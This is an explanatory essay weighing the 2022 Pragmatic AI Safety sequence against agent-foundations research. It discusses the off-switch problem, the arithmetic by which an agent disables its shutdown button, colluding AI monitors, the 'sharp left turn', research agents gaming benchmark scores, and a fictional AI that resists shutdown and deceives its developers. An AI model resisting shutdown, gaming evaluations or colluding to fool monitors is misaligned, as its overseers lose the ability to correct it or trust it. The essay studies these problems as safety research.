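# The Pragmatic AI Safety case for deep learning research over agent foundations

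## What the sequence proposed and what it opposed

*Pragmatic AI Safety* is a sequence of five posts about how to do AI safety research. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published it in May and June 2022 on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum, three linked sites where people discuss catastrophic risks from AI. Hendrycks and Woodside started from the premise that advanced AI might destroy humanity or permanently strip it of control, and asked what research would make that less likely. They wanted safety researchers to use the methods of academic machine learning to study deep learning systems, the kind of AI that companies were already building. They had little faith in agent foundations, an older line of mathematical and philosophical work on idealised agents that is most associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California.

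### The authors and the posts

Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, was then in the last year of a computer science PhD at the University of California, Berkeley. According to his biography in the first post, he spent only one week on general capabilities research, to secure his independence. In that week he invented the GELU, a small mathematical function that many language models use, then switched to safety. In April 2022 Georgia Tech (2022) advertised a talk in which he would present "a pragmatic new roadmap for AI safety". Woodside was a third-year undergraduate at Yale, on leave to work with Hendrycks.

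The posts came out over about a month:

1. *Introduction to Pragmatic AI Safety* (9 May): the diagnosis of the field and the plan of the sequence.
2. *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field* (9 May): how machine learning research works, who succeeds at it, and why theory had helped it so little.
3. *Complex Systems for AI Safety* (late May): lessons from the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as power grids and economies.
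4. *Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities* (late May): how to choose problems, with a critique of "asymptotic reasoning", the habit of judging a safety method against an unlimited optimiser.
5. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (June): a catalogue of twelve research areas, "x-risk" being short for existential risk.

According to the introduction, a sixth and final post would give advice on doing good research and navigating the field. The index of *Pragmatic AI Safety* has only five entries, so the sixth post was apparently never published.

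The fifth post grew out of an academic paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which sorted the open problems into four areas: robustness (withstanding rare events and attacks), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (steering systems) and systemic safety (reducing hazards in deployment). Its co-authors worked at Google, OpenAI and Berkeley, and its examples were mainstream ones, such as self-driving cars that misread stop signs and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Hendrycks and Woodside later explained that much of the academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The post covers largely the same ground but is open about that motive. It also includes criticisms of every area, some of which Hendrycks and Woodside did not share. Its criticisms of transparency research, which tries to understand what happens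 inside a model, are much longer than its case in favour.

### Agent foundations and the off switch

Early in 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2021 paper, described the split in safety research in *More is different for AI* as one between two outlooks, "Engineering" and "Philosophy". Both groups think misaligned objectives are a serious problem that will probably get worse. The engineers believe this because of cases like Facebook's recommender system, and the philosophers because of conceptual arguments like those in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They disagree widely about which risks matter most and what to do about them.

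Agent foundations is on the Philosophy side. Its researchers ask what it means for a machine to have a goal, how it should reason about itself, and what would make it accept correction. On the last question, for example, Nate Soares of MIRI and colleagues defined a *corrigible* system in 2015 as one that, in the wording of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", despite a default incentive to resist.

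That incentive follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent picks whichever action has the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how well things turn out. Finishing its task is worth 1 and being shut down is worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 0.1 probability that its operators will press the off switch before it finishes, and disabling the switch takes effort that lowers utility by 0.01. Its expected utility is 0.99 if it disables the switch and 0.9 if it doesn't. The agent therefore disables the switch, even though the calculation includes no term for survival or hostility.

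Soares and colleagues set five conditions for a utility function that avoids this, which *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) restates plainly. The agent must have an incentive to shut down once someone presses the button. It must have no incentive to prevent or cause the press. It must have an incentive to build successors or helper programs only insofar as they also obey the button. When nobody presses the button, it must do its ordinary job as well as it can.

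The obvious repair is to reward shutdown. If the reward is 1.5, the agent gains by provoking its operators into pressing the button. If it is exactly 1, the agent gains nothing from being shut down or from avoiding it, so it has no reason to fix a broken switch or build a working one into a successor when doing so would reduce its reward by even 0.01. The reward would also have to track the value of carrying on, which changes from moment to moment. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists this repair under the name "indifference", alongside another that relies on uncertainty. In the second repair, the agent does not know what its operators want and treats an order to stop as evidence about it. If the agent thinks a plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, it defers to a well-informed human, because letting the human veto the bad case has an expected value of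 6, while going ahead on its own has an expected value of 2.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a MIRI paper, argues against the second repair, which is based on a formal model called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). If the designers have misdescribed the range of things humans might want, the agent can become confident of something false and then learn nothing from an order to stop. An off switch is meant for cases where every other safeguard has failed, so one that works only while the agent's model of its operators is sound will fail when it is needed.

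This is also the main reason MIRI's researchers thought such questions had to come first. A weak system cannot disable its off switch, so tests on weak systems are little evidence of whether a strong one would. A strong system that resists correction would also resist attempts to fix the mistake that made it resist. And if nobody can write down a goal that gives the right behaviour, even on paper and with unlimited computing power, there is little reason to expect engineers to find one by accident.

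Progress on the off switch has been mixed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a general negative result. The agent's options include shutting down, after which it earns zero forever, and rewiring its reward to a constant more than twice the most it could otherwise earn per step. For a patient reward-maximiser, rewiring beats both honest work and shutdown. With one further ingredient, it follows that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 conditions across the whole class of such problems. Designs with several separate objectives escape the theorem. The proof that a whole family of designs must fail is worth having, and no amount of testing could have supplied it. But the conditions are still being revised after eleven years, which is a long time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on the agent bringing about shutdown,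 on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown.

### Deep learning and its working habits

Deep learning trains a neural network, which is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers show the network examples, measure how wrong its outputs are, and use an automatic procedure to repeatedly adjust every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that engineers cannot fix such a system with a short patch, that they struggle to locate the cause of an error, and that the safety methods of ordinary software will probably not carry over.

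It also complicates the off-switch analysis. A trained network has no line of code that defines its utility function, so there is nothing obvious to check against the five conditions. Agent foundations researchers reply that a capable enough system will act as if it had a utility function, whatever its origin. Much of the later dispute is about whether they are right.

Academic machine learning researchers judge progress through peer review and benchmarks. They post drafts online and then submit them to a few large annual conferences, where anonymous reviewers accept or reject them. Benchmarks are shared tests that give each method a numerical score, so that researchers can compare methods. The best known in 2022 was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Few of the people competing on it cared about labelling photographs, but they used it because methods that did well there tended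 to do well elsewhere. This made it what Hendrycks and Woodside called a microcosm, a small testable problem that resembles the larger one.

Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that peer review is inconsistent. They cited an experiment at the 2014 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in which two committees independently reviewed a tenth of the submissions. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 57%, compared with the 77.5% expected by chance. They still thought that peer review, like democracy, was better than the alternatives, and gave "trial by upvote" as an example of an alternative, a criticism that applied to LessWrong, where they were writing. They valued the machine learning field for its size and its record on technical problems. Hendrycks went through the several thousand papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and judged about 2% of them relevant to safety. He and Woodside wanted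 that share to exceed 30%.

### What they thought had gone wrong

Pragmatic AI Safety argued that machine learning had advanced quickly while safety research had made no comparable progress. In 2012, AlexNet, the network that set off the deep learning boom, was trained on two graphics processors. By 2022, the leading models used thousands.

Pragmatic AI Safety first criticized the older approaches. It called them "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that their researchers had not settled which questions to work on, and said they relied on mathematics to study the risks of systems that did not yet exist. It claimed that such work had made little progress and could not absorb many new researchers. The introduction asserts this without names or examples. The second post argues for it from the record of theory in machine learning.

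Pragmatic AI Safety rated the safety teams at established AI developers more highly, because they worked on real systems and learned quickly from experiments. But their safety work often made models more capable as well. For example, a team that trains a model to give the answers people prefer will end up with a smarter model, because people prefer smarter models. Pragmatic AI Safety also criticised both camps for not giving serious attention to institutions, incentives and safety culture (the everyday attitude to danger inside an organisation or field).

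### The three pillars

The first pillar is machine learning research precedents. On this view, safety consists largely of technical AI problems, and the machine learning community has the best record of solving those, so safety researchers should adopt its habits. They should break a distant goal into microcosms, measure contributions objectively, let many people make incremental progress on a problem, spread effort across a portfolio of topics, submit work to anonymous review, and trust people with long track records.

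The second pillar is minimal capabilities externalities. A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that results from safety research. Hendrycks and Woodside asked researchers to keep such gains as small as possible and to show by measurement that they had. The first two pillars depend on each other. Inviting thousands of machine learning researchers into safety would be a bad idea if most of them sped up AI in the process.

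The third is a sociotechnical view, which considers the people and organisations around a system as well as its code. Pragmatic AI Safety drew on Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents in dangerous industries and ranks safety culture as the most important factor to fix. It also listed deadlines, competition, the size of the safety team's budget and what happens to whistleblowers. Safety researchers usually ask how a project directly reduces risk, and the sequence argued that this question excludes such indirect causes. Richer countries lose fewer children, for example, although nobody can credit economic growth with the survival of a particular child. Statistics can show this effect for child mortality but not for human extinction, as the sequence admitted, so it relied on factors that had helped in other hazardous fields. A reader objected under the third post that those fields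 get to learn from their disasters.

### How much they claimed

Hendrycks and Woodside called their approach "complementary" and wrote that it was meant to stand alongside existing approaches, not replace them. In the fifth post, they also said they did not claim that their areas were the only ones worth pursuing. The third post supports this position by arguing that, under deep uncertainty, a research community should pursue several approaches, even if each member pursues only one. By that logic, agent foundations could remain part of the community's research even if it were fairly unlikely to succeed.

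They thought it was unlikely to succeed, though. In the second post they wrote that the unpredictability of deep learning makes "armchair/whiteboard research less likely to succeed". In the third they called it unrealistic to bet that general AI is best represented as a mathematical object. In the fourth they objected to research agendas that begin by assuming a superintelligence and ask how to prove it completely safe. Hendrycks took a similar view in 2024, in the AI Safety Book's *Conclusion* to its material on complex systems. He called AI safety a "wicked problem" that will probably need continuing work and changes of strategy, and warned against treating it as a mathematical problem that could be solved once and set aside.

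The five posts never use the phrase "agent foundations" or name MIRI. Their descriptions fit MIRI's work better than anyone else's, and readers on those forums would have recognised it, but the identification is an inference. Some of the criticism plainly has other targets. The fourth post rebuts Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, by name, on whether a clever enough system will always find a loophole. The third gives reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, as an example of poor diversification, arguing that the safety community had spent far too much on it.

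The sequence comes closest to discussing the off switch in the fifth post, under "power-averseness", which means building models that avoid gaining more power than a task needs. One reason the authors give is that such models would be easier to shut down and correct. They briefly mention that there was already some research on the tendency to resist shutdown, without saying whose. They proposed estimating how much power a model has and penalising the excess, which needs no theorem about utility functions. One criticism they list is that the drive for power is impossible to counteract, so all such efforts will fail, and they do not reply to it there.

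## Why the authors trusted experiments over theory

Hendrycks and Woodside expected little from agent foundations, mostly because of the history of machine learning. In their second post, *A Bird's Eye View of the ML Field*, they described how researchers had made AI systems more capable, and concluded that safety researchers would have to work in much the same way. Much of the case against theory comes from this post, although most of it is about benchmarks, conferences and PhD students, and fairly little is about safety.

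### Metrics and microcosms

Hendrycks and Woodside thought that machine learning researchers make progress once somebody has turned a vague aim into a number. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore saw defining a good metric as the first step on any new problem. A good metric lets researchers notice even small improvements, so the work of many people adds up. The two distrusted metrics that depend on human judges, who are slow, expensive and inconsistent.

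A metric needs a task, and the task should be a microcosm of the real problem. Someone designing a racing bicycle might start in a wind tunnel, which is simpler than a road but similar enough to be informative. Hendrycks and Woodside gave some gridworlds, toy environments in which an agent moves between squares, as an example of simplifying too far. ImageNet, which involves labelling photographs, was a very good microcosm. Residual connections, which let a signal skip some of a network's layers, helped with that task and later with text and speech.

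Researchers could check that progress on ImageNet carried over to other tasks. If a safety benchmark is meant to represent how future systems will behave, they can't fully check that progress on it carries over until those systems exist.

### The lesson of computer vision

The post's main example is computer vision. In the 1980s researchers treated vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probabilistic models and optimisation. Mathematical solutions have attractive properties, and very able people spent years looking for them. In the 2010s deep learning took over, helped by large image datasets and a lot of computing power. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that vision had never been an applied mathematics problem, and that researchers do not get to choose which paradigm will work. They wrote that someone who starts building a mail-delivery robot by studying differential geometry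 is "overtheorizing".

Pragmatic AI Safety classed deep learning as engineering, in which people often build a thing first and explain it later. It dated the steam engine to 1695 and thermodynamics to 1824. Deep learning had few theories in 2022, and those gave little guidance. Every year, new papers claimed to explain why neural networks work on examples they have not seen, but none settled the question. Even with hindsight, nobody could say for certain why residual connections worked. The main exception, the finding that larger models of the same type reliably perform better, came from measurement.

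Later in the same post, however, Hendrycks and Woodside report that deep learning did not speed up progress in object detection (finding and labelling the things in a picture). It continued the existing trend, and from 2017 progress stalled for longer than it ever had before deep learning. So the older methods had been improving at a respectable rate until better ones replaced them. But by the 2000s many of those older methods already relied on statistical learning, so their progress does little to support the geometric approach.

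The more serious gap in the argument is between building a system and understanding it. The 2023 post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* makes the same inference as Hendrycks and Woodside. It predicts that people will align deep learning systems by experiment because nearly all progress in deep learning has come that way. Nate Soares of MIRI accepts the history. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he wrote that early AI scientists tried and failed to develop a theory of cognition, and that most of the field has since given up trying. He also accepts the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use lots of computing power beat methods designed around human insights. But he denies that it shows there is nothing to learn about how AI systems solve problems internally. He seems to be right, because the lesson is about which methods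 perform best, and a method can perform well without anyone understanding it.

### What survives a change of paradigm

Hendrycks and Woodside used the word "tsunami" for a new method that makes most of the earlier work in a field obsolete. AlexNet did this in computer vision, and BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, did it in language processing. Hendrycks and Woodside asked readers to imagine caring about AI safety in the late 2000s. A person then would have found it very hard to invent a technique that was still useful in 2022, but could have built datasets, recruited researchers or improved the field's safety culture, all of which would have lasted.

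Reinforcement learning was fiddly, and large models had not yet transformed it. Pragmatic AI Safety guessed that they soon would. If so, safety methods designed for reinforcement learning might become obsolete, and safety research on deep learning was the better choice.

This guess was about half right. Large models did transform reinforcement learning, and developers now use it to train models that have already learned from huge amounts of text. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, OpenAI credits heavy investment in reinforcement learning alongside pretraining and alignment. But the advice to favour deep learning over reinforcement learning looks poor, since the leading systems now combine them. The old worry that a system will learn to please whatever hands out the reward also remains. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming",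 in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged faults in how academia judges research. They cited a 2014 experiment in which two committees disagreed about most of the accepted papers, and an analysis of the ICLR 2020 conference, which found that reviewers' scores barely predicted later citations among papers with the same accept-or-reject decision. They thought reviewers favoured complicated methods over simple ones that work, and that awards went too often to theory. They also noted that some authors reported only the datasets on which their method did well. At the conferences Hendrycks and Woodside studied, the most-cited 1% of papers from 2016 had received 52.7% of the citations.

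Pragmatic AI Safety concluded that nobody can reliably judge a new approach just by thinking about it, and that a field has to see which approaches hold up over time. This makes it harder to dismiss agent foundations by reasoning alone, although its researchers had been working for years by 2022. It also warned that people who are good at mathematics have an incentive to think theory is important, and people at successful labs have an incentive to think no new paradigm is needed.

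### The argument in the comments

A commenter on the post objected that all this was true but irrelevant to safety, unless safety amounts to finding good metrics for safe behaviour. The commenter argued that theory should explain precisely such things as why residual connections work, in order to understand systems well enough to notice dangers that the benchmarks miss, rather than to improve performance.

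Woodside replied, noting that Hendrycks had not reviewed the answer. He agreed that usable theory would be much more "ironclad" than engineering by trial and error, and that anyone who thinks trial and error can never make AI safe should work on theory. He didn't share that view, and he expected mathematical proof to contribute little to making deep learning systems safe because it had contributed very little to making them more capable.

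The critic answered that theory had shaped machine learning systems for decades, and that learning had displaced it because it performed better. The critic suggested that a theoretically grounded system might therefore be safer but less capable, and that this tradeoff might be worth accepting. The critic also said that theorists had identified failures before they appeared in real systems, and had worked out attacks on image classifiers before anyone carried them out.

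Both had a point. Theory can predict a failure without supplying a remedy, and the critic's examples are nearly all predictions. Jacob Steinhardt took a similar middle position in *More is different for AI*, where he argued that thought experiments rightly predict strange failures that no existing system shows, but that well-chosen experiments on current systems still tell us a lot about future ones. OpenAI has since made a point similar to the critic's about the limits of benchmarks, cautioning in its system card that failing to observe failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

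The critic's suggestion of a less capable but safer system is weaker. A company will be under pressure to choose a more capable system if one is available, and the suggestion includes no way to change that.

### What the theory is supposed to be for

Agent foundations researchers answer the second post differently, by saying that they were never trying to make networks train better. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, gave the clearest version of this answer in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), two months before the sequence appeared. He started with what he called the "obvious stupid idea" of having people label outcomes as good or bad and training an AI to pursue the good ones. He argued that the AI will learn either to produce things that look good to the labellers or to pursue a goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere. Either flaw may be tolerable at first, but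 both become serious under strong optimisation because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

Wentworth denied that every measure has to fail like this. Suppose an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, and designs it so that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one. An attacker can still learn something from the leak. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leak is its square, the correlation is zero, but the leak reveals whether the signal was 0. The engineer should have required zero *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one signal reduces uncertainty about the other. In this example the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. If it were zero, an attacker could learn nothing about the internal signal from the leak.

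Wentworth called a definition that holds up under this much pressure a "True Name". He described agent foundations as a search for the True Names of things like goals, optimisation and abstraction. With these definitions, researchers could state what they want from an AI, or inspect a trained system for unintended goals. He admitted that people sometimes get things right without a True Name. Markets produced decent nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. But people also repeatedly got markets and encryption badly wrong, and he thought it unwise to count on luck.

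MIRI had earlier used rockets to make a related argument. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares MIRI's research to working out how to land a rocket on the Moon, as opposed to choosing the landing site. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, extended the analogy into a dialogue set in a world that has rockets but no calculus. Its researchers study how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. They know that no one will reach the Moon by cannon, but think that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy. One of the real problems that the cannonball stands for is "logical uncertainty", which is how a mind should reason when it does not know everything its beliefs imply, according to *Agent foundations*, a list of the field's open questions.

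This partly answers the second post's historical argument. A failure to design better networks with mathematics is only weak evidence about whether a goal can be defined mathematically. But both analogies come from fields where someone eventually found the right definitions. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, and Claude Shannon defined information. Neither example shows that "goal" or "human values" has such a definition. One reader also pointed out that the radio case is about shutting out an adversary, which is closer to containing a hostile AI than to building a friendly one.

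*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training does not reliably produce a system that pursues the objective its developers specified, however good the specification. If so, having the True Name of human values would not be enough, because nobody could be sure of getting it into the network. It might still help in checking what the network had learned, if trained systems can be inspected as Wentworth hopes.

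### Automated research as a test of metrics

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic ran an unusually direct test of the second post's claim about metrics by having AI agents do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set agents to work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, with 1.0 meaning that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

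Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, went on to study ten familiar failures, including deception, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways of training a small open model, tested each for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and read each other's results. Each method closed some share of the gap to a perfect score on each of three to five benchmarks, and its overall score was the geometric mean of those shares, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general capabilities. One test for such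 damage was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, and its continued use slightly supports the claim that datasets last.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They worked on benchmarks that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven failures they tackled, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%.

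The contest between people and machines was lopsided. The humans could not try out their ideas and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes the agents look better than they were. But this difference also makes the contest a decent test of what Hendrycks and Woodside believed about research. A process that tried many things and kept what worked did better than people with years of experience who thought hard about the problem. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference.

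The agents needed good metrics, though. When they worked from a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Chen and colleagues also caught agents gaming the score in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky result. The researchers acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

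Somebody still has to decide what is worth measuring, and AI models have been much less impressive at that judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had expressed firm preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Almost every model's score was statistically hard to distinguish from chance, though with so few pairs each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

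The human judges also had trouble, with only 53% agreement before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised it by having the judges talk in pairs and keeping only confident judgements and pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The metric was slow and noisy, as Hendrycks and Woodside had warned metrics based on human judgement would be.

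These results support the second post's claims about what happens after someone has defined a problem. They also make defining problems more valuable, because the work that follows is getting easier. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), suggests having automated researchers test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI work. That is still experimental work, but agent foundations researchers would say that part of defining a problem needs theory.

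### What the theorists have produced

Agent foundations research has continued on a small scale outside MIRI. One group, Dovetail, aims to understand the nature of AI agents through foundational mathematics, according to *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*. The field has also held a workshop at Carnegie Mellon University, where one presenter, who also wrote the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against proxy*, discussed stand-ins for the things we value.

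Agent foundations researchers still disagree about what kind of work they are doing. Alex Altair of Dovetail argued in *Agent foundations* (2025) that the field is neither quite mathematics, which need not describe anything real, nor quite science, which begins with an observed phenomenon. One reader came to accept that it might not need experiments, while another wrote a long reply explaining why the post was unsatisfying. In June 2026, LessWrong contributors were still arguing about whether the field needs empirical grounding. Wentworth's standard is stricter than some of his colleagues' because he thinks the real test of a True Name is to confirm it by both proof and experiment.

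The theory of coherent preferences shows why both theory and experiment matter. Coherence theorems show, roughly, that a trader who can't be drained of money through a series of trades must be maximising expected utility. This is one reason to expect a capable AI to act as if it had a utility function. But in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth described trying to work out the utility function of a financial market. He found an economic result showing that even an ideal market, from which nobody can extract free money, need not have one. A market is made of many traders, and their combined behaviour need not match that of any single agent. A trained network might be more like a market than a trader, and no theorem can settle whether it is.

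CAIS, the organisation Hendrycks directs, studied the question in language models in 2025 and called the work "utility engineering". Its researchers asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. The work applied the sequence's methods to the subject matter of agent foundations. Larger models gave more coherent answers, which gave some support to the theorists' expectation. One worry is that a model forced to choose between two sentences will always produce a preference, even if it has none that guides its behaviour elsewhere.

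AI may now make the theorists' work easier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and that it had already helped solve long-standing open problems. A system like that should be useful when the conditions are fixed and someone needs a proof, for example of whether any single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 off-switch conditions. It is less clear that it could come up with the right conditions. *TASTE* is mildly discouraging, but its proposals were all for empirical research, so it is only indirect evidence about whether a model can recognise a good definition.

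## Whether safety can be improved step by step

Most safety methods are only partial solutions. In their third and fourth posts, Hendrycks and Woodside argued that such methods are still worth having because enough of them could greatly reduce the risk from AI. MIRI's researchers expected most of them to fail at the same time, once AI systems became much more capable and nobody would get a second chance.

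### Judging a method against an infinite adversary

Asymptotic reasoning lets some quantity go to infinity. For example, a critic might object to a filter that blocks harmful actions because an infinitely powerful AI would get past it. Such reasoning can also make people complacent. If future systems will be good at everything, including detecting attacks, there seems to be no reason to work on detection now. According to the fourth post, safety depends on how attack and defence compare and how fast each is improving, which can't be determined by letting both go to infinity.

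Hendrycks and Woodside had four objections to research that tries to prove a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, completely safe:

- **Tractability.** Proofs about deep learning systems will be very hard to get. Even RSA, an encryption method that much of the internet relies on, has no proof that it is unbreakable, and security engineers settle for making attacks harder.
- **Feedback.** Nobody knows what kind of system will become superintelligent, so researchers can rarely tell whether they are making progress.
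- **A single agent.** The research usually imagines one superintelligence working against humanity, when there might be several that restrain each other. A system that is superhuman only at designing weapons could also cause a catastrophe first.
- **People.** Proofs about imaginary systems do little for the safety culture of those who will build the real ones. In a crisis, policymakers will look for methods with a track record.

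They still thought that imagining an all-powerful AI was a useful exercise, as long as it was not the basis of every research agenda.

By 2022, MIRI was not really demanding proof of safety. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people if it did something decisive for humanity's safety. Soares called the pursuit of provable guarantees "silly". They rejected most partial measures because they expected almost no protection from them. But Soares agreed with the critics that theory was progressing slowly. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he estimated that, at the past decade's rate, the work MIRI supported would take a century to yield an adequate understanding of minds.

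### Counteracting systems, standards and layers

People who expect every partial measure to fail often appeal to Goodhart's law. In its original wording, a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it for control, and Hendrycks and Woodside pointed out that a tendency can be counteracted. They did not think the law showed that every objective fails under enough pressure, which would leave no safe way to direct a strong AI. They took it to mean that developers must keep refining an AI's objective, since a stronger optimiser will find smaller errors in it, and must use other systems to restrain the AI.

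Companies pursue profit, sometimes by unsavoury means, but they rarely have their rivals killed, because governments anticipate the temptation and punish those who act on it. Comparable safeguards for AI would include watchdog systems, lie detectors, artificial consciences and filters for power-seeking actions.

Stuart Russell based his argument about loopholes on tax law, which clever companies always get around. Hendrycks and Woodside replied that tax law consists of precise rules. Criminal courts also use standards, such as "reasonable" and "good faith", which a judge or jury applies to each case. When a guilty defendant goes free, it is usually because the evidence was too weak, and hardly ever because of a gap in the definition of homicide. Neural networks can learn such fuzzy concepts, so developers could hold an AI to standards as well as rules.

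No single defence has to be perfect if there are several. Suppose each of three monitors misses one harmful action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one action in a thousand. If they all miss the same actions, together they still miss one in ten.

Hendrycks and Woodside attached two conditions to all this. The first is that no AI may be far more capable than the rest, because such an AI could get past any watchdog and outwit any judge. The second is that the AIs must not collude, which Hendrycks and Woodside hoped research on AI honesty would help prevent. A reader commented under the post that a watchdog is itself an AI that has to be aligned.

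Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences would break the second condition. He imagined one AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, and another that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer can offer the checker half the universe for approving a bad design. The deal works only if the checker can verify the designer's commitment, which Yudkowsky said systems of human-level intelligence could not do. His argument therefore allows that counteracting systems could be useful for a while, though not for as long as the sequence would need them.

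### What an extra nine is worth

In the fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside call going from 99.9% safe to 99.99% safe "highly valuable". They did not specify what the percentages measure. Suppose, for illustration, that each is humanity's chance of surviving a given year. The chance of surviving 100 years is then about 90% (0.999^100) in the first case and about 99% in the second. The expected wait for a catastrophe rises from 1,000 years to 10,000.

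This calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all advanced AIs share a hidden flaw, which will kill everyone the first time one of them becomes powerful enough, and that there is no other danger. The chance of surviving the century is again 90%. But all the risk now falls on one occasion, so better defences in other years don't help unless they also work on that occasion. Twenty years without a disaster before then would be no evidence that the flaw is absent.

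Hendrycks and Woodside answered the objection that humanity gets only one chance by arguing that, although extinction is binary, its probability can be reduced by degrees. This is correct even in the second example, where cutting the chance of the flaw from 10% to 5% halves the risk. Yudkowsky would probably not object, since he was asking for any sizeable chance that some people survive. But he and Soares doubted that work on weak systems would change that probability much.

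The third post gives a separate reason, drawn from the study of complex systems, to pursue a portfolio of approaches at once. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that the factors behind safety often multiply, so a safe design does little good if it costs too much to use or if the company that builds the first very advanced AI ignores it.

A reader objected to the comparison because investors diversify to make their returns less variable, accepting a lower average, whereas AI safety aims to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Whether to split researchers between approaches then depends on how much each extra researcher adds. Suppose one approach has a 30% chance of success with five people and 36% with ten, while a second has a 20% chance with five. If the approaches succeed or fail independently and one success is enough, ten people do better by splitting evenly, with a 44% chance rather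 than 36%. But if neither approach can work with fewer than ten people, splitting guarantees failure. The reader guessed that each extra researcher adds more than the last at first and less later, but did not know which stage safety research had reached.

### The sharp left turn and the first critical try

The best-known statements of the opposing view appeared in the summer of 2022. They contradict the sequence's position, but none of them mentions the sequence itself.

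Soares set out the central argument in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI will begin to work well far outside the situations it trained on, much as humans reached the Moon although evolution never selected for rocket engineers. He calls this the "sharp left turn", and he thinks the AI will keep its capabilities but lose its alignment. Many kinds of training teach the same ways of reasoning and planning, because these work almost everywhere. Training also corrects false beliefs when they lead to bad predictions, but nothing comparable corrects an AI's goals. An AI with the wrong goal that behaves well on every training example gets the same score as one with the right goal.

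Soares cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end at the time. When people became clever enough to understand genetics, they did not adopt the spreading of genes as their purpose, and they invented contraception.

He illustrates the danger with a fictional company called OpenMind. Its staff train an AI to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from games, and to give good answers to moral questions. The AI passes every test, and the staff decide that alignment was easy. Then its capabilities jump, and it begins to resist shutdown and deceive them. OpenMind has taken the sort of small, measurable steps that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend.

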